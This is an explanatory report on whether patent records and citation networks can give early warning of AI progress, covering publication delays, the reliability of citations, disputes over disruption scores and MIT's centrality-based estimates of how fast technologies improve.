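# Patent Citation Networks as Early Warning of AI Progress

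## What does a patent record, and what would count as early warning?

A patent is a legal right to stop other people from making or using an invention for a fixed number of years. A government office grants it after an examiner has checked that the invention is new and useful, and in exchange the owner must let the office publish a description of how the invention works. Patent offices have kept these descriptions for well over a century and sort them by subject, and most list earlier ones that are relevant. Few other records of technical change are as long or as detailed, and economists and engineers have used this one to estimate how fast technologies improve, spot new ones early and follow their spread.

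Governments, companies and researchers would like early warning of progress in artificial intelligence. Whether patents can provide it depends first on what a patent document contains and when people outside the filing company can read it.

### Inside one patent

In 2017, for example, Google applied for patents on the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. Earlier translation networks worked through a sentence one step at a time. The Transformer relates all the positions in a sequence to one another through an operation called self-attention, so computers can do much of the work in parallel and training takes less time (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks*).

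That document is one of the US patents on the design. Its front page names eight inventors and one owner, their employer Google LLC. Most of the rest is description, covering uses from translation and speech recognition to medical diagnosis and image captions. The legal force lies in the claims, the numbered sentences that state exactly what others may not do without permission. *Patent 3144674 Summary* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2023) sets out in full a Canadian patent on the same invention. The first claim covers computers running a network that derives a "query", "keys" and "values" from its inputs and uses them to compute an output for each position. Later claims add narrower details, such as running several self-attention layers side by side.

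Examiners also assign each patent one or more class codes, which help them find earlier inventions. Most of the Transformer's codes begin with G06N 3, the group for neural networks. Offices revise these codes as a field grows. The 2020 US patent carries the code G06N 3/0454, while the European Patent Office's *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2023) lists the invention under codes from a January 2023 edition of the scheme. Anyone who counts patents by class is therefore applying current categories to older inventions. The classes can also group products that an economist would separate, because they follow technical function. The economist Jacob Schmookler found a subclass for dispensing liquids that held both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser.

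A patent also records backward citations, which are the earlier documents it cites. The applicant supplies some and the examiner adds others, which affects how far they can be trusted. A patent citation network represents each patent as a point and each citation as an arrow from the later patent to the earlier one. In *Topology and Evolution of Technology Innovation Networks*, Valverde, Solé and colleagues built one from US patents of 1975 to 2005, with about 2.8 million patents and 18 million links. In the part covering computed tomography, the X-ray scanning method, Godfrey Hounsfield's founding patent is at the centre and has far more links than its neighbours.

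The 2020 Transformer patent cites about thirty scientific papers but only one US patent document, Google's own earlier publication of the same invention. The European search report lists four papers and no patents. A network made only of links between patents would miss nearly all of the work the design drew on.

A patent applies only in the country or region whose office granted it, so an owner who wants wide protection has to file many applications. All the documents that cover one invention make up a patent family. The Transformer's family has 62 published documents in the European record, including five granted US patents, under twelve country or organisation codes. Counting documents would make this 62 events instead of one, which is why most careful studies count families. Some count only international patent families, those published in two or more jurisdictions, reasoning that applicants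 wouldn't pay several offices for an invention they expected to be worthless.

### When an outsider can read it

The dates in the Transformer family show how long each step takes.

| Date | Event | What an outsider could newly read |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2017 | Google files a first provisional US application, a placeholder that fixes the date | Nothing |
| 12 June 2017 | The researchers post their paper | The method, in the paper |
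| 23 May 2018 | Google files the full international application | Nothing |
| 29 November 2018 | The US office and the international system publish the application | The patent text |
| 22 October 2019 | The US office grants the first patent | The final US claims |
| 21 July 2020 | The US office grants a second patent | A printed citation to the 2018 publication |
| 10 October 2023 | The Canadian office issues one of its patents | The final claims of that patent |

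The gap between May 2017 and November 2018 arose because patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after its earliest filing date. The Transformer application appeared six days after that mark. The United States adopted the practice through the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, whose implementing notice, available on govinfo, calls for publication "promptly after the expiration" of the 18 months. Before that, US applications stayed secret until grant, and some owners used the secrecy to surprise competitors with a patent. The legal treatise chapter *Publication of Pending Nonprovisional Applications* notes that publication is now automatic unless the applicant opts out. To do so, according to the statutory wording quoted in BlueIron IP's *MPEP § 1122*, the applicant must certify that no application has been or will be filed in a foreign office with an 18-month rule.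 A company that wants worldwide protection can't certify this, but one that cares only about the US market can keep its application secret until grant.

The researchers published *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which described the Transformer, 20 days after the first filing. Anyone who followed machine translation research could read about the design some 17 months before the patent text became available.

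Forward citations, which are citations from later patents, take even longer to appear. If a rival engineer had read the Transformer application on the day it was published and filed a US application citing it that week, the rival's application would have stayed unpublished until about the end of May 2020. Even then, the citation would not have entered the data until the rival's patent was granted, because US applications published before grant carry no list of references. Some citations appear sooner, because an examiner can cite a newly published document when reviewing a pending application, and European search reports list their references earlier. But the citation in the table, which came from within Google's own patent family, appeared more than three years after the first filing.

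US patent examination is currently slow. Miller Johnson's *More Visibility Into Patent Timing at the USPTO* (2026) puts the average wait for a first substantive response from the US Patent and Trademark Office at 22 months, so an application filed in June 2026 would, on average, get one around April 2028. Crouch's *The Real-Time View* (2026) reports that applications from 2020 take two to four years to reach a final decision, so statistics organised by filing date reflect how the office behaved some years ago.

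### Why the newest years always look thin

These delays cause truncation, an undercount of recent patents and citations. On any given day, most inventions from the previous 18 months are not yet in the published record. Newly published patents have had almost no time to collect citations, so an important patent from last year looks much the same as a trivial one.

Older figures show the size of the effect on grants. The US patent office received about 104,000 applications in 1980. According to Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, it had granted about 65,000 of them by the end of 1984 and a further 1,400 by the end of 1988, with perhaps 300 still to come. The count of grants for 1980 was therefore roughly 97 per cent complete after four years. It would have been far lower after one year, and a chart drawn then would have appeared to show a collapse in invention.

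The same 18-month delay applies to patents on generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and code. A 2024 survey by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, used applications published through the end of 2023, so its coverage of new inventions becomes incomplete from mid-2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It would still include some later inventions whose owners requested early publication. WIPO's 2026 update extends to publications from 2025, most of which should describe inventions first filed by mid-2024.

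Researchers who study the past have simple remedies, such as dropping the last few years of data or comparing each patent only with others of the same age. Dropping recent years is not much use to a forecaster, who wants to know about those years.

### Why economists took up patents anyway

Economists turned to patents largely because they had little other data. Before the late 1950s there were no general statistics on research spending, only scattered counts of scientists in industrial laboratories. In the early 1950s Schmookler hoped that patent counts would measure the output of invention and so help explain the growth of American productivity, but the two series showed little correlation. He then treated patents as an index of inventive effort, which is closer to an input.

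In a 1990 survey of the field, the economist Zvi Griliches called patent statistics "a mirage of wonderful plentitude" in a desert of data, but still thought them worth using. He cautioned that not all inventions are patentable and that owners do not patent all those that are. Many patents cover minor improvements worth very little, a few prove extremely valuable, and it is rarely possible to tell which is which at the outset. Economists call the share of inventions that get patented the propensity to patent. If it changes, the patent count changes even when the rate of invention stays the same.

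Griliches thought that researchers could handle the first two problems in part by staying within one industry, and the third by relying on large numbers, so that good and bad patents average out. To check how well patents track what matters, he used a simple model. In words, its three equations are:

- new knowledge = research spending + luck
- patents = a × new knowledge + error
- economic results = b × new knowledge + other influences

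Substituting the first equation into the second eliminates new knowledge, which nobody can observe directly, and gives patents = a × research spending + a × luck + error. The scatter between patents and spending therefore includes luck as well as error, so patents must track knowledge at least as well as they track spending. This assumes that luck and error are independent and that the error is additive, which Griliches conceded might not hold.

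In the median study, differences in research spending accounted for about 90 per cent of the differences in patenting between firms. Within a single firm over time, the figure fell to about 30 per cent, and Griliches concluded that patents are a much poorer guide to short-term change. The within-firm figure matters more for early warning, because knowing that a large laboratory patents more than a small one does little to show whether this year differs from last year.

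The patent office can also distort the series by itself. Griliches traced a fall in US patent grants in the 1970s to tight budgets at the office, which had slowed the processing of applications, though some people had read the fall as a sign that inventiveness was declining. Griliches still concluded that patent data "remain a unique resource" for studying technical change. Three decades later, *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics* (Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho, 2021) still described the uses and limits of such data as a core issue.

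### Three different warnings

A leading indicator is a measurable quantity that changes before the thing being forecast, early enough to be useful. The lead time of patents is easy to overstate because each patent has both a filing date and a publication date. A researcher looking back may find that filings rose two years before a product reached the market. A forecaster at the time would have had only about six months of warning, since the filings were secret for the first eighteen months. A fair test must use only what patent offices had published by the day of the forecast.

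Forecasters may want warning of quite different things, and a method could succeed at one and be useless for another.

A forecast of speed predicts how fast a technology will improve. Technologies often improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, so performance = starting level × e^(K × years), where K is the improvement rate and 0.693 divided by K is the doubling time in years. A patent-based forecast would give a range for K, specifying the technology and the measure of performance, and it should hold for at least the next two or three years, given how old the newest patents already are. It fails if the measured rate falls outside that range, or if it is no more accurate than extending the trend in past measurements, which takes almost no work.

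The publication delay matters more when K is higher. At a K of 0.1, performance rises by about 16 per cent in 18 months, which is tolerable for a forecaster. At a K of 0.693, a doubling every year, it rises 2.8-fold before the first patent text is public. Forecasters can still estimate K from old patents if it is steady, but if K is rising, those patents will probably show the earlier, slower rate.

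**Emergence.** A second kind of forecast is that a technology that is still small will become important. To count as early warning, it has to come before specialists, investors and journalists reach the same view, ideally by a year or more. A method can miss a technology that later matters, or it can flag dozens that come to nothing. Studies that begin from known successes can detect only the first kind of error. Griliches describes a false alarm in US statistics, which once showed fast-growing Japanese patenting in aircraft when Japan barely had an aircraft industry. The statisticians had counted car-engine patents under aircraft as well.

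A spread forecast predicts which firms, industries or countries will next have a capability that already exists, and roughly when. To be useful, it would have to come before the evidence from products on sale or surveys of use, again by about a year. Adoption may leave no trace in patents, because a hospital or a bank can license or download a model and never file anything. A company can also file a patent on a technique it never uses. The forecast fails if the firms, industries or countries with rising patent counts are not the ones that get the capability.

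All three warnings are hardest to give, and probably most wanted, for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work that produces them. WIPO similarly defines frontier models as the leading-edge systems that represent the current state of the art. The systems that count as frontier change over time, and a patent class such as neural networks includes much work that was never close to the frontier.

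## How far can patent citations be trusted as a measure?

A citation in a patent is a legal statement about prior art, the earlier inventions and publications against which an examiner judges whether something is new. If patent B cites patent A, A describes existing knowledge that B builds on and cannot claim. *Market value and patent citations* (Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, 2005) explains that US applicants have a legal duty to disclose the relevant prior art they know about, but the examiner decides what the final list contains.

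European applicants have no such duty. Examiners there supply most of the citations and aim for short lists, so the same invention can have quite different citations at different offices. *Patent Citation Data in Social Science Research* (Jaffe and de Rassenfosse, 2016) describes a comparison of 657,151 patents filed at both the US and European offices. US patents made up more than 65 per cent of the cited patents at the US office and less than 40 per cent at the European one.

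Researchers who use citation counts to measure importance assume that important inventions receive more of these legal references. Several have tested this assumption against evidence from outside the patent system.

### Do important inventions get more citations?

In *A Penny for Your Quotes* (1990), the economist Manuel Trajtenberg ran an influential early test of patent citations as a measure of value, using computed tomography (CT) scanners. He collected all 456 US patents on the technology from its start to the end of 1986 and counted how often the others cited each one. For a measure of value that didn't come from patents, he estimated how much buyers gained each year from having better machines to choose from, using data on the prices and features of every scanner on the US market and on more than 2,000 sales to hospitals.

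Trajtenberg compared those gains with two yearly patent series, a simple count and a count that weighted each patent by one plus the number of citations it received. A patent with six citations therefore counted seven times in the second series. The correlations below are for patents owned by scanner manufacturers, with the gains measured three months after filing.

| Patent series | Correlation with gain per buyer | Correlation with total gain |
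|---|---|---|
| Simple count | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| Count weighted by citations | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The simple count of patents had almost no relation to value, though it followed research spending closely, with a correlation of 0.93 at a lag of five months. The citation-weighted count tracked value much better. However, these correlations rest on only ten yearly observations of a single technology.

The citation weights also depend on hindsight, because they include citations from patents up to 1986. A forecaster in the 1970s could have used only the simple patent count, which would have misled them. Filings peaked in 1977 at 115 patents, but the estimated gain per buyer fell from 4.78 in 1976 to 0.94 in 1977 and 0.12 in 1978. More than nine-tenths of the decade's gain had arrived by the end of 1976.

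Hall and colleagues used a much larger sample, matching more than half a million patents to 4,864 US manufacturing firms that were publicly traded between 1976 and 1995. They then looked at what was associated with a high Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the book value of its assets. One extra citation per patent was associated with a market value about 3 per cent higher. Firms with two to three times the median number of citations per patent had a 35 per cent premium, and those with 20 or more had a 54 per cent premium.

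The timing in their results is a problem for early warning. At any given date, a firm's market value was more strongly related to the citations its patents would receive later than to those they had already received. The relation was strongest for the part of future citations that could not be predicted from past ones. Before the citations arrived, investors evidently had other information about which inventions were good.

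Prizes give another outside check on citation counts. Carpenter, Narin and Woolf compared patents behind winners of the IR100, an industrial research award, with a matched random sample, and Jaffe and de Rassenfosse report that the winners had far more citations. *Old is Not Always Gold* (2020) puts the average difference at about 50 per cent, both in that comparison and in a 2013 study by Fontana and colleagues. But citation counts vary so much that many ordinary patents must have more citations than many prize winners.

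Czarnitzki, Hussinger and Schneider tested citation measures on a set of "wacky" patents that a WIPO employee had picked out as futile. Plain citation counts were a good guide to importance, but the more elaborate originality and generality scores did worse. These scores measure how widely a patent's backward and forward citations, respectively, spread across technology classes, and both were higher for the wacky patents than for the comparison group.

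### Do citations show that anyone learned anything?

Researchers treat citations as a sign of a patent's importance, and also as a sign that knowledge passed from one inventor to another. A forecast of how a technology will spread would need the second kind of evidence.

In 2000, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty tested whether patent citations reflect flows of knowledge by asking inventors. They showed each inventor some patents that the inventor's own patent cited, and also "placebo" patents on similar technology that it didn't cite. Inventors were clearly more likely to have learned something from the cited patents. But as many as half of the citations did not seem to correspond to any flow of knowledge, and only about a quarter indicated a strong connection, according to Hall and colleagues.

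Inventors don't write most patent citations, which is one reason to be cautious about using them as a measure. In 2001 the US patent office began marking which citations came from examiners. Alcácer and Gittelman (2006), in *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows*, used the new data to show that examiners had inserted two-thirds of the citations on the average patent, and all of the citations on 40 per cent of patents. An inventor may never have heard of a patent that an examiner later found in a database search.

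Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat (2009), in *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents*, examined every US patent granted from 2001 to 2003. They found that examiners added a larger share of the citations in electronics, communications and computer-related fields, and in patents from firms that file a great many. A map of knowledge flows between large computing firms would therefore rely unusually heavily on citations that examiners added.

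Attorneys, as well as inventors, add many of the citations that don't come from examiners. In *Beyond the front page* (2025), Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues surveyed US patent attorneys, who estimated that inventors supply only 20 to 29 per cent of the patent citations that applicants list. For scientific papers on the same lists, the estimate was 50 to 57 per cent. This is mildly encouraging for AI patents, which can cite papers heavily, as Google's Transformer patent does.

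Verluise and colleagues propose using the references in the patent's written description instead. The attorneys thought inventors supplied 29 to 38 per cent of the patents mentioned there, which is better but still a minority. These references tend to connect inventors who live closer together and inventions whose texts are more alike. Forecasters can read them as soon as the application is published, without waiting for a grant, but they are scarcer, at roughly one-fifth of the number on patents' front pages.

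Examiner citations are a problem mainly for claims about who learned from whom, and less so for measuring a patent's importance. If examiners keep citing the same old patent when they judge new applications, that is evidence that other people want to work in the area it covers, whether or not they have read it. Jaffe and de Rassenfosse note that European citations, which come mostly from examiners, still predict the value that owners place on their patents.

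A more serious accusation is that applicants deliberately leave out relevant patents. Lampe estimated in 2012 that they withhold between 21 and 33 per cent of relevant citations. Kuhn, Younge and Marco reassessed that work in *Strategic Citation* (2023) and found no evidence of withholding.

### More citations every year

There is better evidence that applicants cite too many patents than that they withhold relevant ones. Applicants risk losing their own patent if they fail to disclose one they know of, but risk very little by disclosing hundreds of marginal ones. In *Patent citations reexamined*, Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2020) found a dramatic rise in the number of citations made each year, and traced it to a small proportion of patents with very long lists. In recent years, the fewer than 5 per cent of patents with more than 100 backward citations each produced 46.8 per cent of all references.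 Examiners told them that reviewing more than 100 is extremely difficult. As the number of citations rose, the text of citing and cited patents became considerably less similar on average.

The growth distorts any comparison between years, because every citation that one patent makes is a citation that another receives. Suppose a field produces the same number of patents each year, but the typical list grows from 5 citations to 15. The average patent will now receive about 15 citations instead of 5, though nothing about the inventions has changed. Take an older patent with 10 citations and a newer one with 20, each compared with the average for its time:

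| | Citations received | Average for its time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patent | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Newer patent | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |

On the raw count the newer patent looks twice as important. Relative to its contemporaries it is the weaker of the two.

Dividing by the group average in this way is a standard correction, and *The NBER Patent Citations Data File*, a 2001 guide to the main US dataset by Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, recommends it as one of two approaches. But if a whole field really did become more important, dividing by the field's own average would remove that change along with the inflation. A forecaster watching for a surge in AI would therefore remove part of the surge from the data.

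A field-wide average also can't correct for the concentration that Kuhn and colleagues found, because the extra citations go to particular patents. If a company files 40 related patents and attaches the same 300 references to each, every patent on that list gains 40 citations from one decision by one law firm. Counting each citing patent family once would remove much of the problem.

### The dispute over disruption scores

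A well-known argument about whether science is slowing down turns on these faults. In 2017 Funk and Owen-Smith proposed an index of whether an invention displaces earlier work or builds on it. To score a patent, take every later patent that cites it, or cites anything on its list of references, and sort them into three groups:

- *only*: those that cite the patent and none of its references
- *both*: those that cite the patent and at least one of its references
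- *around*: those that cite its references but not the patent itself

The score is (only − both) ÷ (only + both + around), where "only" is the number of later patents that cite the patent but none of its predecessors, "both" is the number that cite the patent and its predecessors, and "around" is the number that cite only the predecessors. It runs from 1, when all the counted patents cite only the patent, to −1, when they all cite both.

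In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk computed this score for about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the first five years after publication. They reported steep declines in every broad field. For patents, the average fell by roughly 79 to 92 per cent from 1980 to 2010, depending on the field. If that is right, inventions have become far more incremental, and a forecaster could reasonably expect fewer sudden breaks.

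But the score depends on the length of the patent's reference list. Say a patent has a short list, and 6 later patents fall under *only*, 2 under *both* and 2 under *around*. Its score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4. Now suppose a cautious attorney had added ten popular patents to the list. Two of the six patents in *only* also cite one of the additions, so they move to *both*, and 20 unrelated patents that cite the additions join *around*. The score becomes (4 − 4) ÷ 30 = 0 for the same invention. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli made this objection in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2024). As lists grow longer, average scores drift towards zero even without any change in the inventions.

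Holst and colleagues (2024) pointed to a different fault. A document with no recorded references scores exactly 1, because *both* and *around* are empty. Many old records have no references only because the database failed to capture them, and such records become rarer over time, so the average score declines. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2024) objected that the patent data left out citations to patents from before 1976, which made patents from around 1980 seem to have fewer predecessors than they did. Restoring those citations removed much of the decline.

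Park and colleagues replied that a statistically significant decline remains even with their critics' dataset and exclusions. They may well be right that some decline is real, but its size is very uncertain, and the original figures for patents are probably much too large. The list-length problem would affect AI patents too, so a fall in their disruption scores would be weak evidence that AI was becoming more incremental.

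### What it means when a paper cites a patent

Scientific papers also cite patents. If AI researchers regularly drew on patents, these citations could show inventions moving into research. In *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles*, Li and Bu (2026) searched for them in 189,073 AI-related articles from 1990 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a free archive of mainly biomedical research. Only 746 articles, about one in 250, had a reference the archive had tagged as a patent.

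Li and Bu then located 1,544 places where authors mentioned those patents and had three language models classify each one by majority vote. The most common purpose was background, and more than half of the mentions were in introductions. Among the background mentions, 92 per cent were neutral in tone. Mentions in which authors said they had used or adopted the patented technology were supportive 56 per cent of the time and were much more likely to appear in the methods section. A count of references does not separate background mentions from mentions of actual use.

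Li and Bu matched each patent-citing paper with up to three similar papers that cited no patents. The patent-citing papers received roughly 12 per cent fewer citations from other papers and about 3 per cent more from later patents. Li and Bu suggest that such papers may appeal more to engineers than to academics, though they didn't test this.

Their archive underrepresents computer science conferences, where much AI research appears, and it misses patents that publishers failed to tag. No human experts checked the models' labels. Even if the true rate were several times higher, the great majority of AI papers would cite no patents. Anyone tracing AI ideas will find very few links from papers to patents, and most of those are probably background citations.

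### Which uses hold up

Nearly all the studies that validated citations used totals or averages over many patents. Trajtenberg added up patents by year, and Hall and colleagues averaged over each firm's whole portfolio. Comparing large groups of patents of the same age, in the same field and from the same office is a reasonable way to judge which group matters more. Random errors largely cancel in a big group, but the effects of a prolific law firm's citing habits don't, so it is worth checking whether a few citing companies account for the result. Researchers have also developed corrections for more complicated network measures, such as comparing a patent's centrality with what it would be in randomly rewired networks, or ranking patents only against others of similar age.

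Patents accumulate citations slowly, so comparisons among recent patents rest on very little data. The median citation is to a patent about ten years old, and Hall and colleagues found that patents from 1975 were still being cited at an undiminished rate 25 years later. *Making Patent Citations Count* also notes that patents in emerging areas may receive few citations even when they represent substantial advances.

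The standard citation list is not enough to show that AI is spreading from one industry to another. A rise in one industry's citations to another's AI patents could reflect a change in how examiners search, so the analyst should at least separate out the examiners' citations, and preferably use the citations in the patents' text.

Citation counts fail as a measure of individual patents. Of the 456 CT patents, 215 had received no citations from others in the set, while Hounsfield's founding patent had 72 and the next highest had 25. Outliers that extreme are informative, but they are rare and take years to show. Gambardella, Harhoff and Verspagen surveyed European inventors about what their patents were worth. Forward citations were the best predictor available, but they explained only a small part of the differences in value. Bessen looked at the most-cited tenth of US patents from 1991 and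 found that owners had let 37 per cent of them lapse by not paying the renewal fees.

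## How does a citation network yield an estimate of a technology's speed?

A team around the engineer Christopher Magee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has used citations across large groups of patents, where citations are most reliable, to estimate a technology's improvement rate, K. The team measured K directly for about thirty technologies and looked for features of their patents that correlated with K. It then used the best of those features to estimate K for technologies that nobody had measured.

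### Measuring K directly

The team starts from the constant-rate formula Q(t) = Q₀ × e^(Kt), where Q is performance and each technology has its own K. This generalises Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, ln Q = ln Q₀ + Kt, whose slope is K. If a lamp's light output rises from 100 to 400 lumens in ten years, K is ln(4) ÷ 10, or about 0.14 per year, and output doubles every five years.

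Someone has to choose what Q measures. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, looked for measures that include what buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, and then searched for values from past decades. They estimated that this can take more than 30 hours for one technology, and for many technologies the records don't exist.

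*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) contains the full collection of 398 data points on 30 technologies. The series for solar panels has 35 points, from 1968 to 2009, while industrial 3D printing and fuel cells have five each. To estimate K, the team used only record-breaking values and, where a series was long enough, only those after 1976. The slowest technology was hybrid corn, with a K of 0.012, and the fastest was optical communication, at 0.651. An exponential curve accounts for at least 90 per cent of the variation in 21 of the 30 technologies.

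The MIT papers give K as a percentage, so a K of 0.19 appears as "19 per cent a year". This is close to ordinary annual growth when K is low, but not when it is high. A K of 2, or "200 per cent", means performance multiplies by e², about 7.4, every year.

### Gathering a technology's patents

To relate K to patents, the team must identify which patents belong to each technology. It uses technological domains, which are sets of inventions that serve one function using one recognisable body of knowledge. Solar panels and wind turbines both generate electricity, but they are separate domains because they rely on different science. Patent classes rarely match domains, since a class tends to be based on only the function or only the science.

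Magee's team addresses this problem with the classification overlap method. For decades, US patents carried codes from both an American and an international classification scheme. An analyst picks the code in each scheme that best matches the technology and keeps only the patents that have both. For milling machines, Benson and Magee kept the patents in both US class 409 and international class B23C. A patent that merely involves milling might get one of those codes, but it is less likely to get both.

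The resulting sets are usable but include some irrelevant patents. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) reports that the share of relevant patents across 28 domains ranges from 67 per cent for electrical information transmission to 97 per cent for fuel cells. The sets vary in size from 154 patents on flywheels to 149,491 on integrated circuit processors.

### Counting the paths through a patent

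The team next scores each patent's position in the citation network using search path node pair (SPNP) centrality, which measures how often a patent lies on citation paths from earlier patents to later ones. Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian proposed this measure in 1989 for finding the main line of development in a body of literature. Batagelj's *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis* later gave a quick way to compute it by multiplying the number of paths that end at a patent by the number that start from it, counting the patent on its own as a path in both cases.

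Take six patents, A to F, in order of date. B and C each cite A, D cites both B and C, and E and F each cite D.

To count the paths ending at a patent, start with 1 and add the totals for every patent it cites. A cites nothing, so its total is 1. B and C each cite A, so they get 1 + 1 = 2 each. D cites B and C, so it gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The five paths ending at D are D alone, B–D, C–D, A–B–D and A–C–D. To count the paths starting from a patent, work backwards in time, again starting with 1 but adding the totals for every patent that cites it.

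| Patent | Cites | Paths ending at it | Paths starting from it | SPNP | Citations received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| B | A | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| C | A | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| D | B, C | 5 | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| E | D | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| F | D | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

A and D have two citations each, so a simple count ranks them equally. D has the higher SPNP score because every earlier patent leads into it and every later patent leads out of it.

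Scores also depend on when they are computed. Before E and F existed, only one path started from D, so D's score was 5 × 1 = 5, the same as A's at that time. SPNP is therefore subject to truncation, as citation counts are.

The MIT predictor partly avoids this problem by using the scores of the patents that a domain's patents cite, rather than the scores of the domain's own patents. It calculates those scores on the network as it stood a year earlier. For a domain made up of E and F, the relevant score would be D's. An analyst can calculate this as soon as the domain's patents and their reference lists are public, without waiting years for other patents to cite them.

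### Turning path counts into a score between 0 and 1

Raw path counts are almost useless for comparing patents from different years. They multiply along chains, so they grow very rapidly as networks get larger and reference lists get longer. Batagelj reports that in two networks of scientific papers the counts exceeded the 20 digits his program could store.

The team corrects for this in two steps, and Triulzi and Magee's data file shows both for each of 5,259,906 US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. A computer first builds 1,000 randomised versions of the citation network and calculates each patent's centrality in each one. Suppose the patents that a given patent cites have an average score of 5,000 in the real network, and the randomised networks give an average of 2,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000. The real value is then three standard deviations above the randomised average,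 a z-score of 3.

The second step ranks these z-scores among patents from the same year. If 90 per cent of that year's patents have a lower z-score, the patent gets 0.90. The average over all the patents in a domain is the domain's mean centrality, X. Since ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 each year, the average for the whole patent system is always about 0.5. X therefore measures how central a domain is compared with other technologies of its time.

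### The equation for K

For the 30 domains with a measured K, the team fitted a straight line relating ln K to X. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, give the result as

K = e^(6.217X − 4.974) × a correction factor.

The correction is there because a line fitted to logarithms gives a middle value of K, and the average is somewhat higher. In the published estimates for the 30 domains it adds roughly 12 to 17 per cent. Without it, the formula gives these values:

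| X | K | Doubling time | Yearly multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 4.5 years | 1.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 15 months | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.86 | 4.5 months | 6.4 |

A rise of 0.1 in X multiplies K by e^0.6217, or about 1.86, so small errors in X matter. If a messy patent set gives an X of 0.75 when the true value is 0.70, the estimated K is 36 per cent too high.

Singh and colleagues offer two possible reasons why citing central patents is associated with fast improvement. A technology that draws on central inventions may gain more from advances made elsewhere, or other technologies may draw heavily on fast-improving ones, which makes those central in the network. In the second case, centrality results from speed and would probably lag behind any change in it. Benson and Magee treat their own patent measures as signs of some deeper feature of a domain, and reject the idea that the measures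 cause the improvement.

### How closely the estimates match measured rates

Benson and Magee had first looked for a predictor among ten simpler measures in 28 domains. The best was the average number of citations that a domain's patents received within three years of publication, which had a correlation of 0.76 with K. The number of patents in a domain had a correlation of 0.33, weak enough that chance could explain it, so a surge in patenting is little evidence that a technology is speeding up. References to scientific papers had a correlation of only 0.2.

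Their preferred equation combined early citations with the average publication year of the patents:

K = 0.141 × (citations within three years) + 0.0155 × (average year) − 31.197.

For an average domain, with 2.96 early citations per patent and a mean year of 2000.7, the equation gives a K of 0.23, which is also the average measured K. The original article rounded the year coefficient to 0.02, so the printed equation gives a K of about 9.3 for the same domain. *Correction* (Benson and Magee, 2016) restored the missing digits. The equation explained 64 per cent of the variation in K.

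Benson and Magee estimated that even a perfect theory could explain only 80 to 84 per cent of the variation in K, because the measured values of K are rough. They argued that inventions missing from the patent record therefore probably account for only a small part of the error. This argument is reasonable for the technologies they studied, which are mostly hardware that companies have patented heavily for decades. It is weaker for a field whose developers keep their best work secret.

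Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, compared a longer list of predictors, including SPNP centrality. In a Monte Carlo cross-validation, they repeatedly chose 15 of the 30 domains at random, fitted a regression to them and estimated K for the other 15. They also did this for each year up to 2015, using only patents granted by then. The centrality of cited patents was the most reliable predictor. Its correlation with K was 0.8, so it explained 64 per cent of the variance, no more than Benson and Magee's two-variable equation had.

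That leaves considerable room for error in individual cases, as Triulzi and Magee's own figures show:

| Domain | X | Measured K | Estimated K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 0.286 | 0.012 | 0.048 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.445 | 0.293 | 0.124 |
| Solar panels | 0.488 | 0.095 | 0.161 |
| Permanent magnets | 0.504 | 0.048 | 0.179 |
| LED lighting | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.281 |
| Optical communication | 0.624 | 0.651 | 0.375 |
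| Electronic computation | 0.782 | 0.330 | 1.020 |

In nine of the 30 domains, the estimate is too high or too low by more than a factor of two. The team fitted the equation to these same 30 domains, so estimates for a new domain would probably be slightly less accurate.

For a new technology with an estimated K of 0.2, the errors imply a rough 95 per cent prediction interval of about 0.05 to 0.6. Its performance could therefore double in a little over a year or take about 14 years. Over five years, the central estimate is a 2.7-fold improvement, with an interval from 1.3-fold to 20-fold.

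Hybrid corn was an early test of whether the approach worked outside the original 28 domains. Barry and colleagues found from field trials that yields improved by 1.2 to 2.4 per cent a year, then applied two patent-based formulas. Only one estimate, 1.5 per cent, agreed with the trials, and only when it was limited to patents filed before 2008, because companies' patenting practices changed that year. The trend in corn yields did not change suddenly, so an analyst without field trials could easily have mistaken the change in filing habits for a change in the technology.

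### Rates for 1,757 technologies

Singh and colleagues then extended the overlap method to sort about 97 per cent of US patents into 1,757 domains, and applied the equation to each, calculating X and K. The mean K was 0.19. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that more than 80 per cent of the domains improved by less than 25 per cent a year. The 20 fastest domains were all software.

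The highest estimate was 228.8 per cent a year. If this corresponds to a K of 2.288, performance doubles every 3.6 months and rises almost tenfold in a year. The journal version lowered the maximum to 216 per cent, for a domain called "Dynamic information exchange and support systems integrating multiple channels". The slowest domain, at about 2 per cent, was mechanical skin treatment for hair removal and wrinkles.

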